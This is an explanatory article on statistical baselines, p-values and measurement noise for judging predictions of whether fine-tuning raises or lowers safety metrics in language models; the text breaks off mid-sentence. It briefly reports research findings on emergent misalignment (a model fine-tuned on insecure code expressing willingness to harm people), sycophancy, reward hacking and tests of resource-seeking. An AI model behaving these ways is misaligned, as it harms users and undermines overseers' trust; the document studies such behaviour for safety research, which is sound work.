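# Baselines for judging predictions of whether training raises or lowers a safety metric

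## What a directional prediction is and how it is scored

A directional prediction is a claim about whether a number will go up or down. People who study the safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have begun to make such predictions about training. Before the model is trained, a forecaster looks at the training plan and predicts whether some measured misbehaviour, such as flattering the user, will increase or decrease. Someone measures the misbehaviour again after training, and the prediction is right if the measurement moved in the predicted direction.

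Without a forecast, the effect of training has to be measured afterwards. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, object that training first and auditing later is slow and expensive, and that it creates the misaligned model before anyone catches the problem. A forecast can also take several times less compute than a training run. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed about 450 seconds of processor time for a prediction on one mid-sized model, while training took between 1,708 and 2,519 seconds. The quality of forecasts is hard to judge because a forecaster with no insight will also be right a good part of the time. The score of that uninformed forecaster is the baseline, and there is more than one candidate for it.

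### Fine-tuning and safety metrics

A language model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's output resembles the training text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, someone trains the existing model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to make it better at a task or to change its manner. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples per dataset, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used 5,400 pieces of code, enough for 43 rounds of adjustment. An intervention is any change of this kind to how a model is trained, including deleting part of a dataset or rewriting the answers in it.

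Reading the training data is often not enough to predict its effect, because training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad yet uneven across evaluation questions.

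A safety metric is a number, measured on a model, that represents some behaviour people want more or less of. Chen and colleagues build theirs from multiple-choice questions, with 200 questions for each of 16 kinds of failure. Each question has four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one question about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments. Three of the answers advise some caution, and the fourth applauds the plan. The model answers every question 20 times, and the metric is the share of answers that are misaligned.

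Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this number is a proxy for how a model behaves in free conversation, and a directional prediction is strictly a prediction about the number. Predicting that it "will rise" is also meaningless until everyone agrees which end of the scale is bad. On Chen and colleagues' metric, a higher score is worse. Schreiber and Goldstein score answers from 0 to 10, with 10 as the best, but reverse the sign when they report differences, so a positive figure means a worse model.

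### Calls, outcomes and the hit rate

The change in a metric is its value after training minus its value before:

$$\Delta = M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}$$

If a model gives sycophantic answers 12% of the time before fine-tuning and 19% after, the change is +7 percentage points. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a paper on how particular training examples influence behaviour, defines change this way. Schreiber and Goldstein instead compare two fine-tuned models, subtracting the score of the one trained on secure code from the score of the one trained on insecure code, to measure what the insecurity adds.

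Whether a safety metric rose or fell can depend on the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured unsafe answers from one model at 40.75% before any fine-tuning, 45.40% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.85% after fine-tuning on secure code. Taken at face value, insecure code raised the rate by 4.65 points relative to the original model but lowered it by 2.45 points relative to the secure-code version, so a prediction of "rise" would be correct only against the original model.

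A direction call is a prediction, for a given model, intervention and metric, that $\Delta$ will be positive or that it will be negative. The hit rate is the share of calls that match the measured direction. (Chen and colleagues ask their forecasters something slightly different, whether a failure mode will rise by a meaningful amount or not. "No" there covers falls and small rises alike, so accuracy on their questions is not a hit rate in this sense.)

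Suppose researchers try 100 interventions, and 80 of them raise the metric. A forecaster predicted a rise for 85 of the interventions and a fall for the other 15.

| | Metric rose | Metric fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "rise" | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Called "fall" | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The hits sit on the diagonal, 70 and 5, so the hit rate is 75%.

The 75% hit rate leaves out most of the information in the table. The rows show that the forecaster was right on 70 of 85 "rise" calls (82%) and 5 of 15 "fall" calls (33%). The columns show that the forecaster caught 70 of the 80 rises but only 5 of the 20 falls. Suppose a second forecaster, given the same 100 interventions, calls "rise" 55 times and is right every time, and calls "fall" 45 times and is right 20 times. The second forecaster's hit rate is also 75%, but they catch all 20 falls. Someone mainly worried about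 rises may still prefer the first forecaster, who missed 10 rises, to the second, who missed 25.

People use two baselines that lead to opposite conclusions about 75% accuracy. It is better than flipping a coin, which would get about 50 of the 100 right, but worse than answering "rise" every time, which would get 80.

### Knowing the direction, having a direction, and correlating

A hit rate that withstands scrutiny is evidence that the forecaster, whether a person or a program, can predict which way interventions will move the metric. Two other claims appear in the same papers and are easily mistaken for this one.

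An intervention can have a consistent direction. The metric may rise every time the same training is repeated with a different random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples). Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found for instance that sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs of the training they studied. This result describes the training, whether or not anyone predicted it. If someone had predicted beforehand that sycophancy would rise, the runs would test that one prediction many times, but they would show little about whether the same person could predict the effect of a different intervention.

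The other claim is that a score correlates with the size of the change. In the work of Chen and colleagues, an AI system reads a dataset and rates how strongly it pushes a model toward misbehaviour, and this rating has a correlation of +0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge after training. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities go up and down together.) That is useful, but a correlation does not depend on which changes are above zero. Suppose five datasets change a metric by +2, +4, +6, +8 and +10 points, and a score ranks them perfectly. Subtracting 7 from each change turns three of them into falls but leaves the correlation with the score unchanged. Predicting direction from such a score therefore also requires a cut-off between rises and falls, which the correlation does not provide. Correct direction calls, in turn, do not show that a forecaster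 can predict size. A forecaster who says "rise" for all five original datasets is right every time without knowing which change will be the largest.

Correlations can also change from one kind of training to the next. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It compares models' scores on a sycophancy benchmark, adjusted so that higher means safer, with how misaligned the models became. The correlation was −0.87 in one training environment, −0.57 in another and +0.31 in a third. The last correlation is weak and not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove a reversal, but there is no obvious reason to trust a rule learned in the first environment when predicting results in the third.

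The clearest evidence that predicting the size of a change is a separate problem from predicting its direction comes from steering, which involves no training and instead adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered one behaviour at a time and measured how the others in a list of 67 changed. Ranking behaviours by how much each one moves on average, whatever is steered, predicted which would move most better than the researchers' own forecasting method did. Whether a behaviour increased or decreased, however, depended on the particular pair of behaviours. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

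Between 18% and 26% of the pairs with a significant effect in both directions had opposite signs like this. A measure of similarity between two behaviours is the same in both directions, so using it as the forecast gets one of the two signs wrong in every such pair. For the effects their method predicted to be largest, Ong and colleagues got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

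### Why predict only the sign

One reason to predict only the direction of an effect is that its size can vary widely between training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their open models with two random seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, the difference between insecure and secure training was 3.06 points on the ten-point scale with one seed and 4.42 with the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.99, which they could not distinguish from zero, with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Someone forecasting the size would also have had to forecast the effect of the seed. In Africa and Mani's work, the spread between runs was often larger than the average effect, and they made the share of runs that moved in one direction their main measure.

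Decisions also often depend on the direction of a change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI study a related problem, which is predicting how an existing model will behave after release. They write that the simplest question for a release decision is whether a misbehaviour is likely to become more or less common. They replay the openings of past conversations with the new model and count misbehaviours in its replies. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. Across all the categories they tracked, the replay method was right 84% of the time. They separately score how close the predicted rates are to the real ones, which they treat as the more ambitious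 test.

The results of Wang and colleagues show what a directional prediction leaves out. They fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking data that carried a hidden preference, such as for pandas, and measured how often the model named the panda as its favourite animal. They made their predictions by averaging the model's internal response to the data and feeding that average back into the original model.

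| Preference for | Before (%) | After (%) | Predicted (%) | Direction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | right | 4.2 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | right | 1.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | right | 76.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | wrong | 79.6 |

As direction calls these score three out of four. The Reagan prediction counts as a hit on equal terms with the one for the UK, although it foresaw a modest drift and the model ended up naming Reagan almost every time. (The record isn't a clean test in any case, since Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the method and kept the best result.)

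Williams and colleagues made this sort of error with what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, an error that a hit rate does not measure.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A forecaster who gets three out of four predictions right could easily have been lucky. Calculating how likely that is usually starts with a null hypothesis, a precise assumption that only chance is at work. For directional predictions, the most common null hypothesis is that each prediction independently has a one-in-two chance of being right. The p-value is the probability of doing at least as well as the forecaster did if the null hypothesis were true. When the p-value is small, either something unlikely has happened or the null hypothesis is false.

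The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly $k$ hits in $n$ calls when each call has the same chance $q$ of being a hit and the calls are independent:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

The first factor counts the ways of choosing which $k$ calls are the hits. With four calls and $q = 0.5$ there are 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong. One of them has four hits and four of them have three, so the p-value for three or more hits is 5/16, or 0.31. A guesser would do as well nearly a third of the time. Even a perfect four out of four has a p-value of 1/16, about 0.06, which still misses the customary threshold of 0.05. (These are one-sided values, which count only results as good or better. Africa and Mani use the two-sided version, which also counts results equally far out in the other direction and, with $q = 0.5$, doubles the figure.)

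For the forecaster with 75 hits in 100, the same sum gives roughly 3 in ten million. This is the probability that someone guessing by coin flip would get a score at least that good, not the probability that the forecaster was guessing. With $q = 0.8$ in the formula instead of 0.5, the same 75 hits have a p-value of about 0.91.

The formula also treats the calls as independent, but direction calls often aren't. If one round of fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, many of Chen and colleagues' 16 metrics may rise together. Correctly calling "rise" on all 16 would then be closer to one correct prediction than to 16 separate ones.

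## Deciding which way the metric really moved

Scoring a predicted direction means comparing it with a measured change, which can be in the wrong direction. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's true rate of sycophantic answers on a certain kind of prompt from 20% to 22%. A researcher tests the model on 200 prompts before training and on 200 different ones afterwards. The expected counts are 40 and 44 sycophantic answers, but chance typically moves each count by five or six, so the second count can easily be lower than the first.

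The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. For a difference between two shares measured on separate prompts it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{200} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

or about 4 percentage points, twice the size of the true change. The measured change falls below zero whenever chance takes away more than 2 points, which is half a standard error, and under the usual bell curve this happens about 31% of the time. (The two counts come out exactly equal in about 4% of cases. The 31% treats half of those as wrong.)

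A wrong-sign error occurs when noise makes the measured change point the opposite way to the true change. Statisticians call this a Type S error, though *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the Type S rate more narrowly, as the chance that a statistically significant result has the wrong sign. In the sycophancy example, only about 8% of measurements would reach significance, and about 9% of those would have the wrong sign.

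Gelman and Carlin analyze a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which the share of daughters seemed to be 8 percentage points higher among attractive parents than among other parents. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 46% of the time and a non-significant one 49% of the time. But when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, a significant result almost never has the wrong sign. In the sycophancy example, an effect that large would be a true rise of about 12 points.

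Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the concept incoherent, arguing that it only rules out an effect of exactly zero and then reproduces the error rate of an ordinary one-directional test. Gelman replied under the post that he now finds the idea useful for estimates in general, including those not selected for significance. This disagreement matters little for direction calls. If a scorer uses every measured sign, significant or not, the relevant number is the plain 31%.

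### What wrong signs do to a hit rate

A call counts as a hit when the forecaster and the measurement are both right, and also when both are wrong. If the forecaster is truly right with probability $a$ and the measured sign is wrong with probability $e$, the expected hit rate is

$$h = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $e = 0.31$, the factor $1-2e$ is 0.38, so a forecaster's measured advantage over a coin flip is only 38% of the true advantage. The table gives results for several sizes of true change, all with a starting rate of 20%, 200 prompts before training, and 200 different prompts after.

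| True rise (points) | Wrong sign (%) | Perfect forecaster (%) | Truly right 80% of the time (%) | Coin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| 2 | 31 | 69 | 61 | 50 |
| 5 | 12 | 88 | 73 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 99 | 79 | 50 |

The coin stays at 50% because it matches a wrong sign as often as a right one. Noise lowers the score for always predicting "rise". If 80% of the true changes are rises of 2 points and the rest are falls of 2 points, that score also drops from 80% to about 61%. So a hit rate of 61% may come from a rather good forecaster scored with a poor measurement, and it makes more sense to compare it with a ceiling of 69% than with 100%.

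Nobody knows the true changes, but a researcher can still estimate $e$ by measuring every change twice, with fresh prompts each time. Two independent measurements agree on the sign with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 57% when $e$ is 0.31. (If $e$ differs a lot between interventions, this method underestimates its average.)

The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the calls. This assumption fails when researchers test many interventions on one model and measure the starting point only once. If that measurement gives 17% when the true rate is 20%, every intervention that truly lowers the rate to 18% will on average look like a 1-point rise. Calling "rise" every time then scores well even though these interventions lowered the rate. The obvious remedy is to measure the starting model more carefully, which takes little extra work because there is only one.

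### Pairing by prompt

Using the same prompts before and after removes part of the noise at no extra cost. Some prompts invite sycophancy more than others, and one of two separate sets may simply contain more of them. With a single set, that kind of luck largely cancels. If $A$ is the score on a prompt after training and $B$ the score on the same prompt before, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

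When both versions of the model tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference shrinks. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third between the scores.

With yes-or-no answers, only the prompts on which the answer switches matter. If the answers before and after were unrelated, about 66 of the 200 prompts would switch. Suppose instead that 18 prompts start to produce sycophancy and 14 stop. The net change is still 4 prompts, or 2 points, but the standard error is now

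$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.07 - 0.02^2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

and the chance of a wrong sign falls from 31% to 24%. A perfect forecaster would score 76%.

This amount of switching is realistic for two language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which here is 0.16. Most of the remaining variance comes from models answering the same prompt differently each time, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces it. On a test of 164 coding problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging. These tests all measured correctness, so the figures may not carry over to safety metrics. But a model and its fine-tuned version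 are probably more alike than two arbitrary models, which would make pairing more useful.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a safety test of whether a model turns down chances to expand its own resources or role. The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan pairs the answers by wording but treats the question as the unit of evidence, because six paraphrases of one question are not independent. Two rounds of answers from the same, unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points.

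For a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points. For models that did so 85% or 63% of the time, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points. His test of harmful requests had only 35 questions, and the smallest changes it could detect were 11 to 23 points, which implies standard errors of roughly 4 to 8 points. A measured fall of 5 points on a test of that size leaves the direction of the true change quite uncertain. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

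### Seeds, epochs and temperature

More prompts and more answers give a better measurement of one trained model, but they don't account for randomness in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this randomness in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. Their safety metric was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

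Changing only the seed could change this score substantially. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. All these models were still clearly more harmful than the ones they started from, so the seed affected the size of the change but not its direction. Training for more epochs either kept the score at its raised level or raised it further.

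Smaller effects were less dependable. Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the original after one epoch but slightly less safe after enough further training, so the correct prediction of direction depends on when training stops.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, affected some models more than others. The Llama models were on average more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single trained model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no visible effect on Mistral. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets, it became less harmful, which they suspect is due to safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

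The seed counts as noise when a prediction is about the intervention in general, because one run is then only a sample, but not when it is about one particular training run. Suppose the true change varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combining this with the paired standard error of 2.8 gives $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.1$ points, which brings the wrong-sign rate back to 31%. Pairing still helps, since the rate would be about 35% without it. But even a perfect measurement of a single run would leave the rate at about 25%, and only more training runs can lower it further.

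Other settings can determine whether a change is visible. Kaplan took a model that can reason step by step before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model gave the aligned answer on self-interest 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Anyone predicting the direction of a change therefore needs to specify such settings in advance.

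### Changes near zero

Many interventions barely move a metric, and for these the measured sign is close to a coin flip. Suppose 100 interventions produce 45 clear rises, 15 clear falls and 40 changes too small to tell from noise, with the measured signs of those 40 happening to split evenly. The scorer can treat the 40 unclear changes in several ways, and the choice affects how well an uninformed forecaster would score.

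| Treatment of the 40 small changes | Coin (%) | Best single answer every time (%) | Highest score one can expect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the measured sign | 50 | 65 ("rise") | 80 |
| Drop them | 50 | 75 ("rise") | 100 |
| Count each as half a hit | 50 | 65 ("rise") | 80 |
| Add the outcome "no clear change" | 30 if it calls only rises and falls | 45 ("rise") | 100 |
| Ask only whether the metric clearly rose | 50 | 55 ("no") | 100 |

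Dropping small changes is simple and makes the remaining signs more reliable, but it can discard most of the data. If every true change were 2 points, as in the opening example, keeping only significant results would lower the wrong-sign rate from 31% to 9% but discard 92% of the cases. It also changes what the score measures. A forecaster who scores 80% on the remaining cases can predict the direction of changes that turn out to be large, but nobody knows before training which changes those will be. The higher score that Williams and colleagues reported for misbehaviours whose rate had changed a lot has the same limitation. Anyone who drops cases should report how many and should fix the rule before seeing the predictions.

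Counting each small change as half a hit keeps all 100 cases in the denominator. On average, this gives the same scores as using the noisy signs, but without their random variation. The half-hits add no evidence, however, because forecasters get them whatever they predicted. A p-value should therefore be computed from only the 60 clear cases.

A third outcome, "no clear change", is the most honest description of the data, and it is tempting to conclude that guessing now scores one third. That is true only if the calls, or the outcomes, are spread evenly over the three options. In general, a forecaster whose calls are unrelated to the outcomes has an expected score of

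$$p_{\text{rise}}\,q_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}}\,q_{\text{fall}} + p_{\text{none}}\,q_{\text{none}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of calls of that kind and each $q$ the share of outcomes. A coin that only ever says "rise" or "fall" gets 30% in the example, because it can be right only about the 60 clear cases. Someone who always says "rise" gets 45%. And if 80 of the 100 changes were unclear, "no clear change" every time would score 80% with no insight whatever, so beating one third would mean very little.

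"No clear change" can also mean either a small change or an imprecise measurement. Kaplan distinguishes the two with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. A bound of plus or minus 2 points means the metric hardly moved, while a bound of plus or minus 15 means the researcher can't tell whether it moved.

The remaining option is a size threshold, which can work as a filter. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated users rather than of training, uses one this way. It tests whether simulated users and real people agree on which of two AI assistants does better on measures such as how much the user learns. It scores only comparisons in which the difference measured with real people reached 0.15 on Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random result from one group beats a random result from the other,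 minus the chance of the reverse. The simulator agreed with real people on 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics and 26 of 35 in expert questions, and both figures were tested against 50%. The results were stable for cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.20.

The filter uses only the human data, so it doesn't favour comparisons that the simulator got right, and a coin flip still scores 50%. But a difference can be large enough to pass the threshold and still have the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues had about 60 participants in each part of the study, divided into three levels of knowledge. With 20 people per level and unrelated ratings, chance alone would typically move Cliff's delta by about 0.18, which is more than the threshold. Some of the human directions may therefore well be wrong, in which case the simulator probably agrees with the true directions somewhat more often than 73–74% of the time.

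The question can also include a threshold, as in "will the metric rise by more than 2 points?" A coin flip still scores 50% on average, but always answering "no" scores higher as the threshold increases, because fewer changes exceed it.

### The two-gate label

Chen and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to define the outcome, but apply a significance test first. Their collection of forecasting questions, AlignmentForecastBench, requires a yes-or-no outcome for every combination of a model, a training dataset and a failure mode. The outcome is "yes", meaning that the failure mode emerged, only if the change passes both the significance test and the threshold.

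A change must first pass a one-sided paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each of the 200 questions, Chen and colleagues subtract the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning from the share after. The test ignores differences of zero, ranks the others by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For example, if four questions had differences of +0.30, +0.15, +0.10 and −0.05, their ranks would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the positive ranks would add up to 9 out of a possible 10. If each sign were a coin flip, 2 of the 16 possible patterns would give 9 or more, so the p-value is 0.125. The change passes if the p-value over all the questions is below 0.05. A t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped data, but on most of these questions the model almost never picks the misaligned answer.

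This gate alone lets too much through. With 200 paired questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. So Chen and colleagues also fine-tune each model on six harmless sets of factual questions and answers, in subjects such as astronomy and law, and record how far each failure mode drifts. The second gate requires the average change to exceed a floor

$$\tau = \hat{\mu} + K\hat{\sigma}$$

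where $\hat{\mu}$ is the mean drift over the six harmless runs and $\hat{\sigma}$ its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.4 points, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a $K$ of 3, for instance, the floor would be 1.9 points, and a significant rise of 1.2 points would get the label "no".

They choose $K$ separately for each model. Six datasets can be split in 20 ways into three that set the floor and three that test it. For each split, they count how often the test datasets, which should be harmless, get a "yes". $K$ is the smallest value on their grid that keeps the average false-positive rate at or below 5%. When they tested the whole procedure on harmless data not used to choose $K$, the false-positive rate was 0.76%. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but a strict floor also means that some real, modest rises get a "no".

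The labels are fairly stable. Chen and colleagues simulated fresh sets of 20 answers per question and found that 2.2% of all labels and 5.9% of the "yes" labels would flip. With 80 answers per question, both figures fell to about 0.5%. Most of the instability came from four "yes" cases with rises of less than 1 point, which flipped 32% of the time. Such cases exist because some models drift so little on harmless data that their floor is close to zero. The simulations hold the questions, the floor and the trained model fixed, so they leave out the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

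The floor is based on only six runs per model. One of the six harmless datasets, on health, also appears in the test set. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the floors without it, 8 of the 426 test labels changed, all from "no" to "yes". The base rate also depends slightly on the choice of floor. Of the 426 test cases, 95 count as "yes" under the standard rule, 90 if the rise must also exceed 1 point, and 81 if it must exceed 2.

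A "no" covers both falls and small changes, so a forecaster could do very well on these questions without being able to tell a fall from no change. Chen and colleagues left falls out deliberately because they set out to forecast only increases. Testing for direction would require a second label for clear falls, with its own one-sided test and a floor on the other side of the harmless drift. The uninformed score would then depend on how many of the 331 "no" cases were falls.

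## The half-rate baseline and the arguments for it

The half-rate baseline assumes either that the forecaster guesses at random or that the metric is as likely to rise as to fall. People often justify comparing a hit rate with 50% by pointing out that a metric can only go up or down, but two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, as with a lottery ticket that can only win or lose.

### A forecaster who flips a coin

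Suppose a forecaster calls "rise" with probability one half, using a coin that has no connection to the outcome. Let $r$ be the base rate, the share of cases in which the metric rose. The coin matches half of the rises and half of the falls, so the expected hit rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Guessing by coin flip gives the right answer for half the metrics on average, whatever share of them rises. If 80 of 100 metrics rise and 20 fall, the guesses are right on average for 40 of the rises and 10 of the falls, or 50 in total. If all 100 rise, the average is still 50.

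This argument assumes nothing about the interventions. Its premises hold for anyone who guesses by tossing a coin, so a person who knows nothing about training can still guarantee an expected score of 50%. Always predicting "rise" doesn't guarantee this, because it scores 20% if 80% of the metrics fall.

The tosses are also independent, even when the outcomes are not. If one round of fine-tuning raises 16 metrics together, the number of correct tosses still follows a binomial distribution with a mean of eight. A p-value computed against 50% is therefore exact for a coin-tosser, but a small p-value rules out only coin-tossing. The argument doesn't cover forecasters who have leanings, as real ones do, such as someone who predicts "rise" most of the time because they expect most fine-tuning to do harm.

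### Outcomes that split evenly

The other argument assumes that each metric is as likely to rise as to fall, given everything the forecaster knows when making the prediction. Each prediction then has a 50% chance of being right, so every rule has the same expected hit rate, whether it is "always predict a rise" or an elaborate AI system.

The claim that training raises a safety metric as often as it lowers it is empirical and can be false. In Africa and Mani's experiments, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs, so someone who predicted "rise" every time would have scored about 75% without any insight. A person with no idea which way a metric will move may reasonably put the odds at even, but that doesn't make the claim true, because the metric may still rise nine times out of ten.

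An even split between rises and falls overall is not enough to justify a 50% baseline. Suppose 50 of 100 changes are rises and 50 are falls, but 40 of the rises are in sycophancy, 40 of the falls are in reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), and the other 20 changes are in other metrics. A forecaster who always predicts "rise" scores 50%, but one who predicts "rise" for sycophancy and "fall" for reward hacking, and tosses a coin for the rest, would score 90% on average.

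Correct predictions aren't necessarily independent, even when each metric is equally likely to rise or fall. Someone who predicts "rise" for 16 metrics that always move together gets a perfect score half the time, while the binomial formula, which assumes independence, gives a chance of 1 in 65,536.

### Directions with an arbitrary sign

Sometimes the sign of a prediction is arbitrary. Suppose a researcher records a model's internal activity on many texts, as a long list of numbers for each text, and looks for the direction $v$ along which the activity varies most. The opposite direction, $-v$, is an equally good answer, because

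$$\mathrm{Var}(v \cdot x) = \mathrm{Var}(-v \cdot x)$$

The software returns either $v$ or $-v$ for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. If the researcher uses $v$ as a probe (a way of reading a property off the model's internal activity) and predicts a rise for every dataset with a positive reading, reversing the sign of $v$ reverses every prediction. The same holds for a steering vector found this way, since adding $v$ and adding $-v$ push the model in opposite directions.

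By contrast, the sign of a probe built from labelled examples has a fixed meaning. If the researcher subtracts the average activity on honest answers from the average on sycophantic ones, a positive reading means "more like the sycophantic answers", so a forecast in the wrong direction is an error.

If a probe's sign is arbitrary, its expected hit rate is 50% averaged over the two possible signs, but the same sign applies to every prediction, so the actual hit rate can be far from 50%. Suppose an uninformative probe puts 90 of 100 datasets on one side, and the metric rises for 80 of the 100. The probe gets about 74 hits if the sign makes those 90 predictions "rise", and about 26 with the opposite sign.

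### Two options in random order

A designer can randomize the correct answer to each question by asking for a comparison. For example, the designer can ask which of two training runs will leave the model more sycophantic, rather than whether one run will raise sycophancy, and flip a coin for each question to decide which run to list first. The first run is then the right answer with probability one half, so a forecaster who ignores the content of the questions has an expected score of 50%.

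Wen, Si and colleagues used comparisons like this for AI research in general in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each question describes a goal and two ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), and the task is to predict which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and dropped ties. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has the same format, with pairs from public leaderboards.

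Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

The system judges every pair twice, once in each order, so that the order is balanced. An answer counts as correct only if the system picks the better idea both times, which affects the score expected from guessing.

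| Guesser who ignores the content | Score under this rule (%) | Score with half a hit for inconsistent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses once and names the same idea both times | 50 | 50 |
| Tosses again for each order | 25 | 50 |
| Always picks the idea shown first | 0 | 50 |

50% is the right baseline only for a guesser who is consistent. Because inconsistent answers count as wrong, the 77% is, if anything, too low, but low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning or search scored 42% on 600 pairs, nearly four standard errors below 50%, perhaps because it often changed its answer with the order. With search it scored about 52% on the full test, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But if it gave consistent answers on, say, 70% of the pairs, it was right on about 74% of those. Counting an inconsistent answer as half correct would avoid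 the problem.

Balancing the order also doesn't prevent a rule based on the ideas' content from beating 50%. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and researchers presumably publish more often when their new method wins, so always picking the newer idea might score well above 50%. Wen and colleagues checked for this by splitting the pairs by whether the newer idea had won. Their system was about equally accurate on both groups. A system that always picked the newer idea would get every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other.

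They repeated the check with 289 other features that a language model suggested, such as mathematical complexity. Accuracy averaged 81% where the feature favoured the winning idea and 69% where it favoured the losing one. The system seems to use some of these features without depending on them.

The smaller tests are less conclusive. On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4%, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.04 against 50%. A majority vote of five expert researchers scored 48.9% on the same pairs. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which the model cannot have seen, the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

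### Choosing the sign afterwards

When a probe's sign is arbitrary, it is tempting to look at the outcomes first and then keep whichever sign fits them better. A useless probe then scores above 50%. Suppose its ten calls are no better than coin flips and $k$ of them are right. Reversing the sign would make $10-k$ right, so the better of the two has an expected hit rate of

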